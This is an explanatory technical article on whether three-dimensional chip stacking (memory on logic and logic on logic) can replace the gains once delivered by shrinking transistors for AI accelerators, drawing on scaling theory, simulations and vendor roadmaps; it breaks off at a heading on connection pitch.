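# Whether three-dimensional chip stacking can sustain AI compute growth as transistor scaling slows

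## What did shrinking transistors provide, and what would stacking have to replace?

Three-dimensional chip stacking, or 3D integration, means placing two or more layers of active circuitry on top of each other and wiring them together vertically. Memory makers have sold stacked chips for years. Many engineers now expect stacks of memory and processors to continue the long improvement in computing that came, until recently, from shrinking transistors. To do that, stacking would have to replace what smaller transistors used to provide.

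### What a smaller transistor delivered

A transistor is an electrical switch. A chip factory prints billions of them onto a round wafer of silicon and then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the cost of making a transistor was falling exponentially. Engineers came to call this Moore's law. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the fall to the fact that a chip cost about the same to make however many components it held. Each time engineers halved the area of a transistor, a die of the same size and price carried twice as many.

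Smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the relationships for the MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all digital chips, and the result now bears the name Dennard scaling. The rule is to divide every dimension of the transistor, and every voltage in it, by the same factor κ, which has typically been about 1.4 per generation. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic for a logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical step:

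- The area of the gate falls by κ², to about half, so a die of the same size holds twice as many gates.
- The time the gate takes to switch falls by κ, to about 0.7 of its old value, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy of each switch falls by κ³, to about 0.36 of its old value. That energy is proportional to the capacitance of the wiring (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the supply voltage. Shorter wires cut the capacitance by κ, and the lower voltage accounts for the other κ².

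Power per unit of area is the product of gates per area, capacitance per gate, clock rate and voltage squared. Under Dennard's rule these change by factors of κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ², so power per unit of area stays the same. A single change, shrinking the transistors, therefore let a new die do about 2.7 times the switching of the old one (twice the gates at 1.4 times the speed) with the same power, the same heat per square millimetre and about the same cost.

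### How each gain slowed

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, after a length. A 130-nanometre (nm) node once had features 130 nm across, but newer names are marketing labels that don't correspond to any physical dimension, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes. They include N5, N3 and N2, the "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" processes of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024.

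The energy gain ended first. It depended on lowering the supply voltage, and in 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that this voltage had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm node of the early 2000s. The reason was leakage. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. The rate of growth depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron. Making the transistor smaller changes none of these, so engineers could not keep lowering the threshold. With the threshold fixed, a lower supply voltage saves energy only by slowing the transistor down.

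If voltage stays constant, Dennard's product is κ² instead of 1, so power per area doubles with every generation. Even at a fixed clock rate, the product is κ, a rise of 40 percent. In the years before the mid-2000s, designers made the problem worse by raising clock rates about twofold per generation, well beyond what the faster gates alone allowed. In the mid-2000s they stopped doing this and began to use the extra transistors for more units working in parallel, since two units at half speed can do the work of one fast unit with less power. AI processors, with their thousands of arithmetic units, are an extreme case of this approach.

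Cost per transistor levelled off a few years later. A chart in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review shows it tracking Moore's law fairly well from 2004, then beginning to flatten around 2012. At the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading research conference, Milind Shah of Google said that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next since the 28 nm node. Semiconductor Digest presents his statement as confirmation of a 2014 prediction by the head of MonolithIC 3D, a company with an obvious interest in alternatives to shrinking. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's N3 had about 56 percent higher density than the previous generation and about 35 percent higher wafer cost, which leaves roughly 15 percent more transistors per dollar. "Flat" may therefore be slightly too strong, but doubling density at constant cost used to give 100 percent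 more, and SemiAnalysis called the N3 figure the weakest for a major process in over fifty years.

SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die that holds data the processor is about to use, has nearly stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the circuit storing one bit took up 0.021 square micrometres (µm²) on both TSMC's N5 process and the newer N3E, while logic kept shrinking. TSMC's *Memory* lists the same area for N2, where a gain of 1.1 times in overall SRAM density came from better design around the cell. WikiChip Fuse estimated that on a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM, the SRAM would cover 17.6 percent of the die on N16, 22.5 percent on N5 and nearly 30 percent on N3. A growing share of each expensive new wafer therefore goes to memory that gains almost nothing from the newer process, which is one of the practical reasons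 for moving that memory to a separate layer.

Logic density is the gain that has lasted longest. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of about 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2, with the warning that such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of circuits. The next steps are small. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), the A14 process, due in 2028, will fit 1.2 times as many transistors per area as N2 on a typical mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits. It will run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* gives the top of each range as a maximum. A13, a further shrink due in 2029, will save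 6 percent of area, according to TSMC (2026).

These gains are much smaller than those of a generation under Dennard's rule. Doubling density once takes nearly four steps of 1.2, and matching the old cut in energy takes about three savings the size of A14's. The old cut also came with higher speed, not in place of it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review writes that the cost and energy advantages of scaling have "nearly stopped". That looks right for cost but goes too far for energy, since using a quarter less power is still worthwhile. At that rate, though, a designer who wants ten times the computation from the same electricity will wait a long time.

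### What is inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, the processor that data centres use to train and run AI models, is a package of many dies. The largest are the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can print only about 850 mm² in one exposure. This reticle limit caps the size of a single die. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gets around this limit by using two dies of 104 billion transistors each, as PC Gamer's *TSMC makes the world's graphics chips* describes.

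Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies. Each stack is made of dies of DRAM, the dense and comparatively slow memory that computers use as main memory. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that run through each die, carry signals up and down the stack. DRAM and logic need very different manufacturing processes, so they cannot share a die. HBM instead puts a lot of DRAM close to the processor and connects the two through a very wide interface.

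Logic and HBM both sit on an interposer, a slab of fine wiring that links them. According to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2024), small solder joints called microbumps attach the dies to the interposer, which rests on a base of organic resin and connects the dies to the outside world. The package can be much larger than any die. TSMC now produces packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit and plans one with 14 times the area for 2028, with room for about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. At 850 mm² per reticle, the 2028 package would measure about 11 cm on a side.

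### Four ways to join dies or layers

Placing dies next to each other on an interposer is called 2.5D packaging. It increases the number of transistors in a package by spreading them over a larger area. A signal from one die to another goes down through a microbump, sideways through the interposer and up again. The maker has to pay for the interposer as well as the dies, so 2.5D integration raises the cost per transistor, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes, although mixing old and new processes can still lower the cost of the whole product.

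In true 3D integration, the dies are stacked on top of each other and signals pass directly between them. The oldest method connects the dies with the same microbumps, and most HBM works this way. Microbumps stay tens of micrometres apart because their solder melts during assembly, and joints too close together would merge.

Hybrid bonding joins two dies or wafers without solder. The manufacturer polishes them until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together, so that the copper pads on one fuse with those on the other and the surrounding insulating material bonds too. The pads can then sit a few micrometres apart. AMD uses hybrid bonding commercially in the Ryzen 7 7800X3D, a desktop processor with an additional SRAM die on the processor die.

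In monolithic 3D, the factory builds one layer of transistors, covers it, and builds the next layer on the same wafer, rather than joining finished dies. Lithography aligns each layer with the one below about as precisely as it aligns a chip's ordinary wiring, so the vertical connections can be less than a micrometre apart.

The pitch, or distance between neighbouring connections, matters so much because connections are spread over an area. On a square grid, the number of connections per mm² is one divided by the square of the pitch in millimetres. A pitch of 40 µm (0.04 mm) gives 1/0.0016 = 625 connections per mm², and a pitch of 6 µm gives about 28,000.

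| Method | What makes the connection | Typical pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5D packaging | Microbumps to an interposer, then sideways wiring | 40 µm | 625 |
| 3D with microbumps | Solder joints between stacked dies | 40 µm | 625 |
| 3D with hybrid bonding | Copper pad to copper pad | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| 3D with hybrid bonding, fine end | Copper pad to copper pad, usually on whole wafers | 1.5 µm | 440,000 |
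| Monolithic 3D | Vias made along with the layers | Below 1 µm | Above 1 million |

Moving from microbumps to hybrid bonding at 6 µm multiplies the number of connections by 44, and shrinking the pitch to 1.5 µm multiplies it by another 16. A die at the reticle limit could fit about half a million connections with microbumps and well over 300 million at 1.5 µm. Fewer are available for data, because many have to carry power. The pitch is also shrinking gradually. TSMC expects to stack A14 dies on A14 dies from 2029 with 1.8 times the connection density of its N2-on-N2 stacks, which corresponds to cutting the pitch by a quarter, for instance from 6 µm to 4.5 µm.

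### The trillion-transistor forecast

Liu and Wong (2024) made a well-known case for the optimistic thesis in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Mark Liu was then the chairman of TSMC and H.-S. Philip Wong its chief scientist. They held that the capability of an AI system is "directly proportional to the number of transistors integrated into that system". The reticle limit prevents one die from holding enough transistors, so the industry has to connect many dies, which they described as "going beyond 2D scaling into 3D system integration". They wrote that within ten years AI would need a graphics processor (GPU) with a trillion transistors, about ten times the number typical in 2024. They forecast that "within a decade a multichiplet GPU", meaning one built from several connected dies, "will have more than 1 trillion transistors" (quoted in PC Gamer). For the connections between dies,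 they saw "no reason why the interconnect density can't grow by an order of magnitude".

Both men spoke for a company that sells the packaging in question, but their forecast looks likely to come true. According to The Component Club's *TSMC Working Towards One Trillion Transistor Devices* (2026), TSMC said at its 2026 European symposium that it was working towards a trillion transistors per package by 2030. That target proves little about stacking, because a GPU could reach it on time without any logic die on top of another, although PC Gamer took it to mean that chips would have to be stacked. The package that TSMC plans for 2028 has room for about ten large logic dies, and ten dies like those in the B200, laid side by side, would hold 1.04 trillion transistors.

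The forecast about connections is bolder. Increasing their density tenfold means dividing the pitch by about 3.2, from 6 µm to just under 2 µm. Geometry doesn't rule this out, but it would take about four steps the size of the one TSMC has announced for 2029.

Sceptics argue that stacking adds transistors without improving any of them. In their view, a second layer costs about as much to make as the first, uses as much energy per switch and has to send its heat out through the same surface. They accept that shorter wires between memory and logic are a real gain, but think designers can get it only once or twice, whereas each shrink of the transistor used to be followed by another.

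### Four yardsticks

We can't tell which of the two theses is right by counting transistors, because transistors are useful only if someone can supply them with data, power them, cool them and pay for them. Four other measures come closer to settling the question.

- Transistors per footprint: the number of transistors in a die or stack, divided by the area it covers seen from above. A 2.5D package leaves this unchanged. Two equal layers double it, but the next doubling takes four layers and the one after that eight.
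- Bandwidth per operation: the bytes per second that memory can deliver, divided by the operations per second that the logic can perform. Shrinking tended to make this worse, because arithmetic speed grew faster than the speed of memory, a tendency known as the memory wall. Here stacking could do better than the thing it replaces.
- Energy per operation: the joules that one operation takes, with the energy for fetching its data included. A generation under Dennard's rule cut the switching part to about 0.36 of its old value. Multiplied by the number of operations per second for each square millimetre of cooled surface, energy per operation also gives the heat flux, the power that cooling has to carry away from that area.
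- Cost per operation: the price of a working package plus the electricity it uses over its life, divided by the operations it performs in that time. Twice the gates at 1.4 times the speed for the same money used to cut the hardware part to 0.36 as well. In a stack this measure depends heavily on yield, the share of manufactured dies or stacks that work, because whoever buys the good ones also pays for the rest.

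## How much does placing memory on top of logic gain?

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Bandwidth per operation therefore fell to about a fifth of its 2012 level. Placing DRAM directly on the logic die could reverse some of that fall, though the size of the gain depends on the accelerator's workload.

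### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a request, an accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Each token depends on the one before it, so the accelerator can't start on the next one early. For every token, it has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, from memory into the logic die, because the SRAM there is far too small to hold them. Cerebras and Groq built large chips full of SRAM to avoid this, but Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

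Decode does very little arithmetic with each weight it reads from memory. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 4-bit weights need four operations per byte read. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B300 accelerator at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, or about 1,700 operations per byte. More than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity is therefore idle when it generates text for a single user.

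Suppose a model must read 100 GB of weights to generate each token. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerator has a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, so reading them takes 0.1/22 seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds (ms), and a single user gets at most 220 tokens per second. Tripling the bandwidth to 66 TB/s would cut the read time to 1.5 ms and raise the limit to 660 tokens per second, while faster arithmetic would change neither the read time nor the limit.

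Prefill is different because the accelerator can use each weight for every token of the prompt before it reads the next weight. If the 100 GB consist of 100 billion 8-bit weights and the accelerator performs 10 quadrillion operations per second, each token needs 200 billion operations, which take 20 microseconds. A prompt of 2,000 tokens then needs 40 ms of arithmetic but still only 4.5 ms of reading. The accelerator can do both at the same time, so tripling the bandwidth saves almost nothing. Training also works on many tokens at once, so arithmetic mostly limits it too.

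Huawei makes one version of its Ascend 950 accelerator for prefill and another for decode. According to Epoch AI, both use the same logic die, but the prefill version has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the decode version has 4 TB/s. Huawei is short of HBM and keeps it for the decode version, which needs it most.

### How batching weakens the gain

Companies that run large models usually group requests into a batch, so that the accelerator reads each weight once and uses it for every request. Under the assumptions above, producing one more token for each request takes either the time needed to read the weights or 20 microseconds times the number of requests, whichever is longer.

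| Requests in the batch | Total tokens per second at 22 TB/s | Total tokens per second at 66 TB/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 660 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 33,000 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 50,000 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 33,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| 250 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 |

The arithmetic units are fully busy at 50,000 tokens per second. The slower memory reaches that limit with about 230 requests, beyond which extra bandwidth does not increase throughput.

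The table understates the gain from stacking for real batches because it leaves out the key-value (KV) cache, a record of earlier tokens that the accelerator has to reread for each new one. Each request has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text, so requests in a batch can't share these reads. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the accelerator has to read 350 GB per step for a batch of 250 requests. That takes 15.9 ms at 22 TB/s and 5.3 ms at 66 TB/s, so the gain is threefold again.

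Many current models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If a model has 256 experts and each token uses 8, a batch of 250 requests sends only about 8 tokens to each expert, so the accelerator reuses each weight about 8 times instead of 250. Ma and Patterson add that models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens and need larger caches. They also mention diffusion models, which generate all their tokens together and refine them over several steps. This mainly takes arithmetic, so much of the demand for bandwidth would disappear if diffusion models replaced today's language models.

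### Connecting through the edge or through the face

HBM already gets its bandwidth from having many wires. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares a stack of HBM4, the current generation, which has 2,048 data wires, with an ordinary memory module, which has 64. The wires run at about the same speed in both, but the stack delivers 40 times as much data, up to 2 TB/s. A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the stack has to sit on an interposer, less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor.

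Memory beside a die has to connect through the die's edge. A square die N millimetres wide has an area of N² square millimetres, and the amount of arithmetic it can hold is proportional to that area. Its perimeter is 4N millimetres, so if each millimetre of edge carries a bandwidth b, the total bandwidth is 4bN. The bandwidth per unit of arithmetic is then proportional to 4bN/N² = 4b/N. A die twice as wide does four times the arithmetic with twice the bandwidth, so each operation gets half as much data.

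Shrinking transistors has a similar effect on a die of fixed size, because more arithmetic units fit within the same perimeter. Placing several dies side by side doesn't help either, because the edges where two dies meet have to carry the traffic between them, leaving only the outer edges for memory.

Memory above or below the die can connect across the whole face. If each square millimetre carries a bandwidth f, a die N millimetres on a side has a total bandwidth of fN². The bandwidth per unit of arithmetic is then proportional to fN²/N² = f, so it no longer falls as the die gets larger.

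Hybrid bonding also allows far more connections. Eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data wires in total, while an 800 mm² die with hybrid bonding at a 6 µm pitch has room for about 22 million copper pads. If 1 percent of those pads carried data, each at 1 gigabit per second (an eighth of the speed of an HBM4 wire), they would deliver 28 TB/s.

HBM makers have less room to improve. A stack's bandwidth rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026, a factor of 16, because signals became 8 times as fast and the number of wires doubled. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026) explains that speeding up signals through the TSVs is difficult. Makers have instead added more TSVs, which take up area on every die in the stack.

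### Where the energy saving comes from

Shorter wires save energy because they have less capacitance, as smaller transistors do. In an HBM system, a bit travels down the stack to the base die, across that die to its edge, through the interposer and across the logic die to the arithmetic units. In a DRAM-on-logic stack, it can go almost straight down to those units. Because there are so many wires, each can also run slowly, which allows simpler, lower-power circuits at both ends.

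Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 40 watts and 1,638 GB/s for an HBM4 stack, which works out to about 3 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per bit. *LaMoSys3.5D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites prototypes of DRAM bonded to logic that use 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit. If the two figures cover the same parts of the system, which is uncertain, bonding DRAM to logic would cut energy per bit by a factor of 3.5 to 4.6.

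At 3 pJ per bit, 22 TB/s of memory traffic takes about 530 watts, and tripling the bandwidth would raise that to about 1,600 watts. At 0.7 pJ per bit, 66 TB/s takes about 370 watts, so an accelerator with stacked DRAM could have three times the bandwidth and still use less power to move data than accelerators do now. For the single user in the earlier example, the energy to read 100 GB of weights falls from about 2.4 joules per token to less than 0.6.

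Stacking shortens the wires between memory and logic, but that doesn't reduce the energy used inside the DRAM. Before the DRAM can deliver any data, it has to activate a whole row of cells. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical row at about 2 kilobytes and notes that programs that read only part of a row waste time and energy.

### Ma and Patterson's two designs

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, distinguish two ways of stacking memory and logic. One is to put arithmetic units into the HBM base die, which until now has mainly passed data between the stack and the outside. The connection between this die and the DRAM above it doesn't change, so the bandwidth is the same as for ordinary HBM. Power falls by a factor of 2 to 3 because the data no longer has to leave the stack. A designer could do this with existing HBM, but it wouldn't raise the limit of 220 tokens per second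 in the example above.

The alternative is a custom 3D design whose new memory interface has more and denser connections, which can raise both bandwidth and bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson give no separate figure for this design. They estimate that near-memory processing as a whole, with memory and logic on separate dies close together, achieves 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. That category also includes products without 3D stacking, such as a Marvell chip that sits next to ordinary DRAM modules. Their paper proposes research, and its ranges are estimates from the literature, not measurements of one system.

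A more radical idea is to put small processors on the DRAM dies, next to the memory cells. Ma and Patterson call this processing in memory, and they accept that it delivers more bandwidth per watt than logic on a separate die, at 5 to 10 times standard memory. They still prefer separate dies for data centres, mainly because of software. Each processor inside the memory can reach only its own bank of 32 to 64 MB, so programmers would have to cut a model with 100 GB of weights into at least 1,500 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. With logic on a separate die, a piece can be as large as 16 to 32 GB, and four may be enough.

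Ma and Patterson also argue against processing in memory because logic made in a DRAM process is slower and uses more power. It takes space from the memory cells, and a DRAM die can tolerate little extra heat. They add that customers would have to buy special memory in small volumes from few suppliers. They think the approach could still work for phones, which run smaller models for one user. Their argument is persuasive for data centres, because a fivefold gain is better than a tenfold one that programmers can't use.

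### What the simulations found

Few commercial accelerators stack DRAM on logic, so the best estimates of the speedup come from simulations. Mo and colleagues, at Imperial College London, Peking University and the group Tile-AI, developed DeepStack to search possible designs for systems of many stacked chips. Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Alibaba, designed LaMoSys3.5D, a system that places nine DRAM-on-logic stacks side by side on an interposer. Nobody has built LaMoSys3.5D or a system designed with DeepStack.

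| | Mo and colleagues, DeepStack | Wang and colleagues, LaMoSys3.5D |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked hardware | 4 DRAM layers with 13.1 TB/s and 64 GiB for each 800 mm² of logic | 5 stacks for prefill (10.6 TB/s, 32 GB each) and 4 for decode (26.2 TB/s, 64 GB each) |
| Baseline | Nvidia H100 and H200, with arithmetic scaled back to a 7 nm process | 24 Nvidia A100s |
| Workload | Large Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models; 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | Models with 13, 32 and 70 billion weights; programming, reasoning and long documents |
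| Decode | Up to 2.79 times the throughput for a batch of 1; 1.30 to 1.48 times for a batch of 1,024 | 17 times less time between tokens |
| Prefill | About equal to the H200 | 2.13 times longer until the first token |
| Main assumption | Equal total area of logic, 25,600 mm² | Published maximum power, not power in use |

DeepStack's results agree well with the simple arithmetic. The stacked design has 2.7 times the bandwidth of the H200 and is up to 2.79 times as fast for a single request. With 1,024 requests, most, but not all, of the advantage is gone, as one would expect from caches and experts. The stacked design also performs 27 percent fewer operations per second than the scaled H200, partly because the memory's control circuits take up area on the logic die. When Mo and colleagues used the program to set the number of DRAM layers and adjust the network between chips, the gain for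 one DeepSeek model at a batch of 1,024 rose from 1.30 to 1.73.

Adding memory layers increases usable bandwidth only up to a point. Data takes time to arrive, and the logic die needs buffer space for all data in transit, so usable bandwidth is at most the buffer size divided by the delay. At 13.1 TB/s and a delay of 100 nanoseconds, for instance, 1.3 MB is always in transit. In the simulation, each connected layer also took area from the arithmetic units and their buffers. Usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers and was 40 percent lower at twelve.

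Mo and colleagues compared their model with an emulation of their own 3D chip and with a real server containing eight Nvidia B200s. The error was below 5 percent for the emulation and averaged 13 percent for the server. Because the server uses ordinary HBM, that test supports how they model arithmetic and the network, but not how they model memory stacked on logic.

The baseline's age is a bigger problem. Rubin has 22 TB/s for two large logic dies, or about 11 TB/s each. The stacked die in DeepStack has 13.1 TB/s, only a fifth more. Memory makers and Nvidia have therefore achieved most of the simulated bandwidth gain with HBM beside the processor, although this uses more energy. Stacked designs can go beyond four layers. The decode stacks of LaMoSys3.5D have roughly three times Rubin's bandwidth per square millimetre of logic.

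LaMoSys3.5D has a weaker baseline, the A100, which dates from 2020 and has a bandwidth of only about 2 TB/s. The 13-fold difference in bandwidth would explain most of the 17-fold reduction in time between tokens. The rest probably comes from sending some data straight from the DRAM to the arithmetic units without storing it in SRAM first. Total throughput was only slightly higher, at 3,466 tokens per second against 3,370. This may be because Wang and colleagues fixed the number of incoming requests at one, two or four per second, which limits any system's output.

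The paper's main result is 62 percent more throughput per watt than the A100 system, nearly all of it from lower rated power. The nine stacks have a combined maximum of about 4,700 watts, compared with about 7,300 for the A100s. Real systems seldom run at their maximum, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller. Users would wait longer for an answer to begin but then receive it much faster, which suits long reasoning better than short questions about long documents.

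On this evidence, DRAM stacked on logic could plausibly give two to three times the bandwidth of the best HBM systems of the same date, at a third to a quarter of the energy per bit. HBM stacks doubled their bandwidth every three to four years between 2013 and 2026, so a factor of 2.7 equals about five years of that progress. Most of this large gain comes from a single change in where the memory sits, and later gains would depend on finer pitches, bigger buffers and better DRAM.

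### Products announced for 2026 to 2028

Memory makers are moving toward DRAM-on-logic in stages. For HBM4, Samsung moved the base die from a DRAM process to a 4 nm logic process, mainly to save power and area. According to Tom's Hardware, the company next plans to move functions from the processor into this die, which frees space on the processor for arithmetic. The last stage of its plan, zHBM, places the DRAM stack directly on top of the processor and removes the interposer link between them.

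Nvidia is developing its own HBM base dies, which take over some of the memory control from the logic die. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims 30 percent more bandwidth than HBM4E, the version due after HBM4, 15 percent less HBM power, and 25 percent more area for arithmetic. These are the company's own figures for a product it has yet to sell, but they suggest that designers can get part of the benefit of stacking without putting memory on the processor. Nvidia's longer-term plans include stacking memory directly on logic.

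Micron is working on two kinds of memory that sit on top of a processor, vertical HBM (vHBM) and vertical edge inference memory (vEIM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026) adds that both use hybrid bonding and heat-spreading structures, with a target of 2 TB/s at very low power. They will use a DRAM process that Micron plans to start producing in the second half of 2027, so neither is likely to ship before then. An HBM4 stack already delivers 2 TB/s, so if Micron's target also refers to one stack, the new memory would use less energy but would not be faster.

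PieceMakers, a smaller company from Taiwan that designs DRAM, has set an earlier target of 2027 for shipping memory that it bonds directly to processors, according to *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026). It is aiming at edge devices, which run AI outside data centres. These are an easier place to start because they serve few users at a time, which is when bandwidth helps most, and their models are small enough to fit in a single stack.

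HBM beside the processor will keep improving in the meantime. Micron's roadmap has HBM4E in 2027 and HBM6 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). Even inside HBM, the move to hybrid bonding is slow. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports that SK hynix, another large maker, is delaying it until HBM5. For data centres, DRAM on top of the main processor therefore looks like a technology for the end of the decade.

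### Capacity, coupling and standards

Stacking limits memory capacity because the DRAM can cover only the die it sits on, while HBM can spread across the package. In DeepStack, four layers hold 64 GiB for each 800 mm² of logic, compared with 141 GiB for the H200, though this comparison doesn't count the area of the HBM stacks. A model with 100 GB of weights would need two such stacked chips just to hold the weights. The batch of 250 requests with large caches, where extra bandwidth still gave a threefold gain, takes up 350 GB and would need six stacked chips or three H200s.

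Splitting a model over more chips also adds bandwidth, but the chips have to exchange results for every token. These messages are small and frequent, so Ma and Patterson consider network latency more important than network bandwidth. Denser DRAM won't solve the problem soon either. They write that the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, and that the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

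Designers can add layers for capacity alone, without connecting each one directly to the logic. In DeepStack, the designs that used the least energy per token had more layers but fewer connected ones, although every layer makes the stack harder to cool. Designers can also combine several kinds of memory. Ma and Patterson suggest stacks of flash, the storage in phones and memory cards, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM. Flash responds slowly and wears out with frequent writes, so it could store the weights, which don't change while a model is in use, but not the KV cache.

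Stacking also ties the memory to one logic die. The pads of the two dies have to line up, and in LaMoSys3.5D the logic die can't be larger than the DRAM above it. A new processor may therefore need new memory. The designer also has to settle the balance between bandwidth and arithmetic early, and the best balance depends on the workload. For one DeepSeek model, Mo and colleagues found that about nine layers were best for decode with small batches, six or seven for decode with large batches, and two for prefill with large batches. Huawei was able to make one logic die for the Ascend 950 and pair it with two kinds of memory. With DRAM on top, it would have had to design the die for both kinds from the start or make two different dies.

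HBM avoids much of this because it follows an industry standard. A company can design an accelerator for HBM4 and then buy the memory from any maker whose stacks meet the specification. DRAM-on-logic has no common interface, and Ma and Patterson think the industry may need one. Until one exists, a designer has to choose a memory supplier before finishing the processor, and switching suppliers could mean redesigning the chip.

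## What does stacking logic on logic gain, and can it stand in for smaller transistors?

Stacking DRAM on a processor delivers data faster but adds no arithmetic units. To replace what smaller transistors used to provide, engineers also have to stack logic on logic. The second layer adds transistors, and it can bring connected parts of a circuit closer together, so signals travel through shorter wires and take less time and energy.

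### How folding a circuit shortens its wires

In each clock cycle of a processor, signals leave one set of storage elements, pass through a chain of gates and must reach the next set before the cycle ends. The slowest route, called the critical path, limits the clock rate of the whole circuit. On modern chips, the wires often cause more of the delay along that path than the gates do.

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, and its delay is proportional to their product, so delay grows with the square of the length. Designers limit this with buffers, small circuits that refresh the signal along the way. Splitting a wire into k equal pieces divides the wire's delay by k, because each piece has 1/k² of the original delay. But each buffer adds its own delay and uses area and energy.

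Stacking shortens wires. Splitting a square block of circuitry evenly over two layers halves its footprint and shrinks each side by a factor of √2, so a wire from one side to the other becomes 29 percent shorter. The vertical connection between the layers adds only a few micrometres. The shorter length halves the delay of a wire without buffers, while a wire with buffers at regular intervals has 29 percent less delay and needs 29 percent fewer buffers. Returns diminish with more layers because wire length falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four layers and cutting it to a third takes nine.

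Shorter wires also take less energy to charge. If wires account for two thirds of a circuit's capacitance and become 29 percent shorter, each operation uses about 20 percent less energy, even though the transistors use as much as before. The faster signals can bring a larger gain, because they let the designer raise the clock rate, or keep it and lower the supply voltage. A lower voltage slows the transistors, but the faster wires make up for it. Since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 10 percent cuts the remaining energy by 19 percent.

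Huawei has published figures from a real chip that fit this geometry. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, reports that folding a representative processor core shortened its wires by about 30 percent and removed more than half of the buffers in the clock network, which carries the timing signal to every part of the circuit. A later paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), reports that wires became 20 percent shorter on the folded paths of typical cores and up to 70 percent shorter on some critical paths. In one block, the clock wiring became 28 percent shorter and the number of clock buffers fell from 43,600 to 19,000. The number of buffers fell by a larger percentage than the wire length, probably because many wires became short enough to need no buffer.

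### Moving whole blocks or splitting them

The simplest way to use a second logic layer is to move whole blocks onto it. AMD already does this with the added SRAM die in its desktop processors. Its MI350X accelerator puts the circuits for input, output and communication between dies in a base die under the compute dies, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Epoch AI notes that the MI450X stacks a die made with TSMC's N2 process on a base die made with N3P, a version of N3.

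Stacking dies lets AMD choose a process for each function. Moving SRAM and input/output circuits to an older process has little downside and frees space on the expensive die for arithmetic. Stacking also shortens the routes between blocks, but the wires inside each block stay the same length, so a core gains little clock speed or efficiency from stacking itself.

To shorten those wires too, a designer has to split a single block's gates between the layers. Signals then have to cross between layers in the middle of a calculation, within one clock cycle. Engineers can design and check each die largely on its own when blocks stay whole, but once a block is split, their software has to place gates on both layers together and check the timing of paths that run through both.

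### How close together the connections have to be

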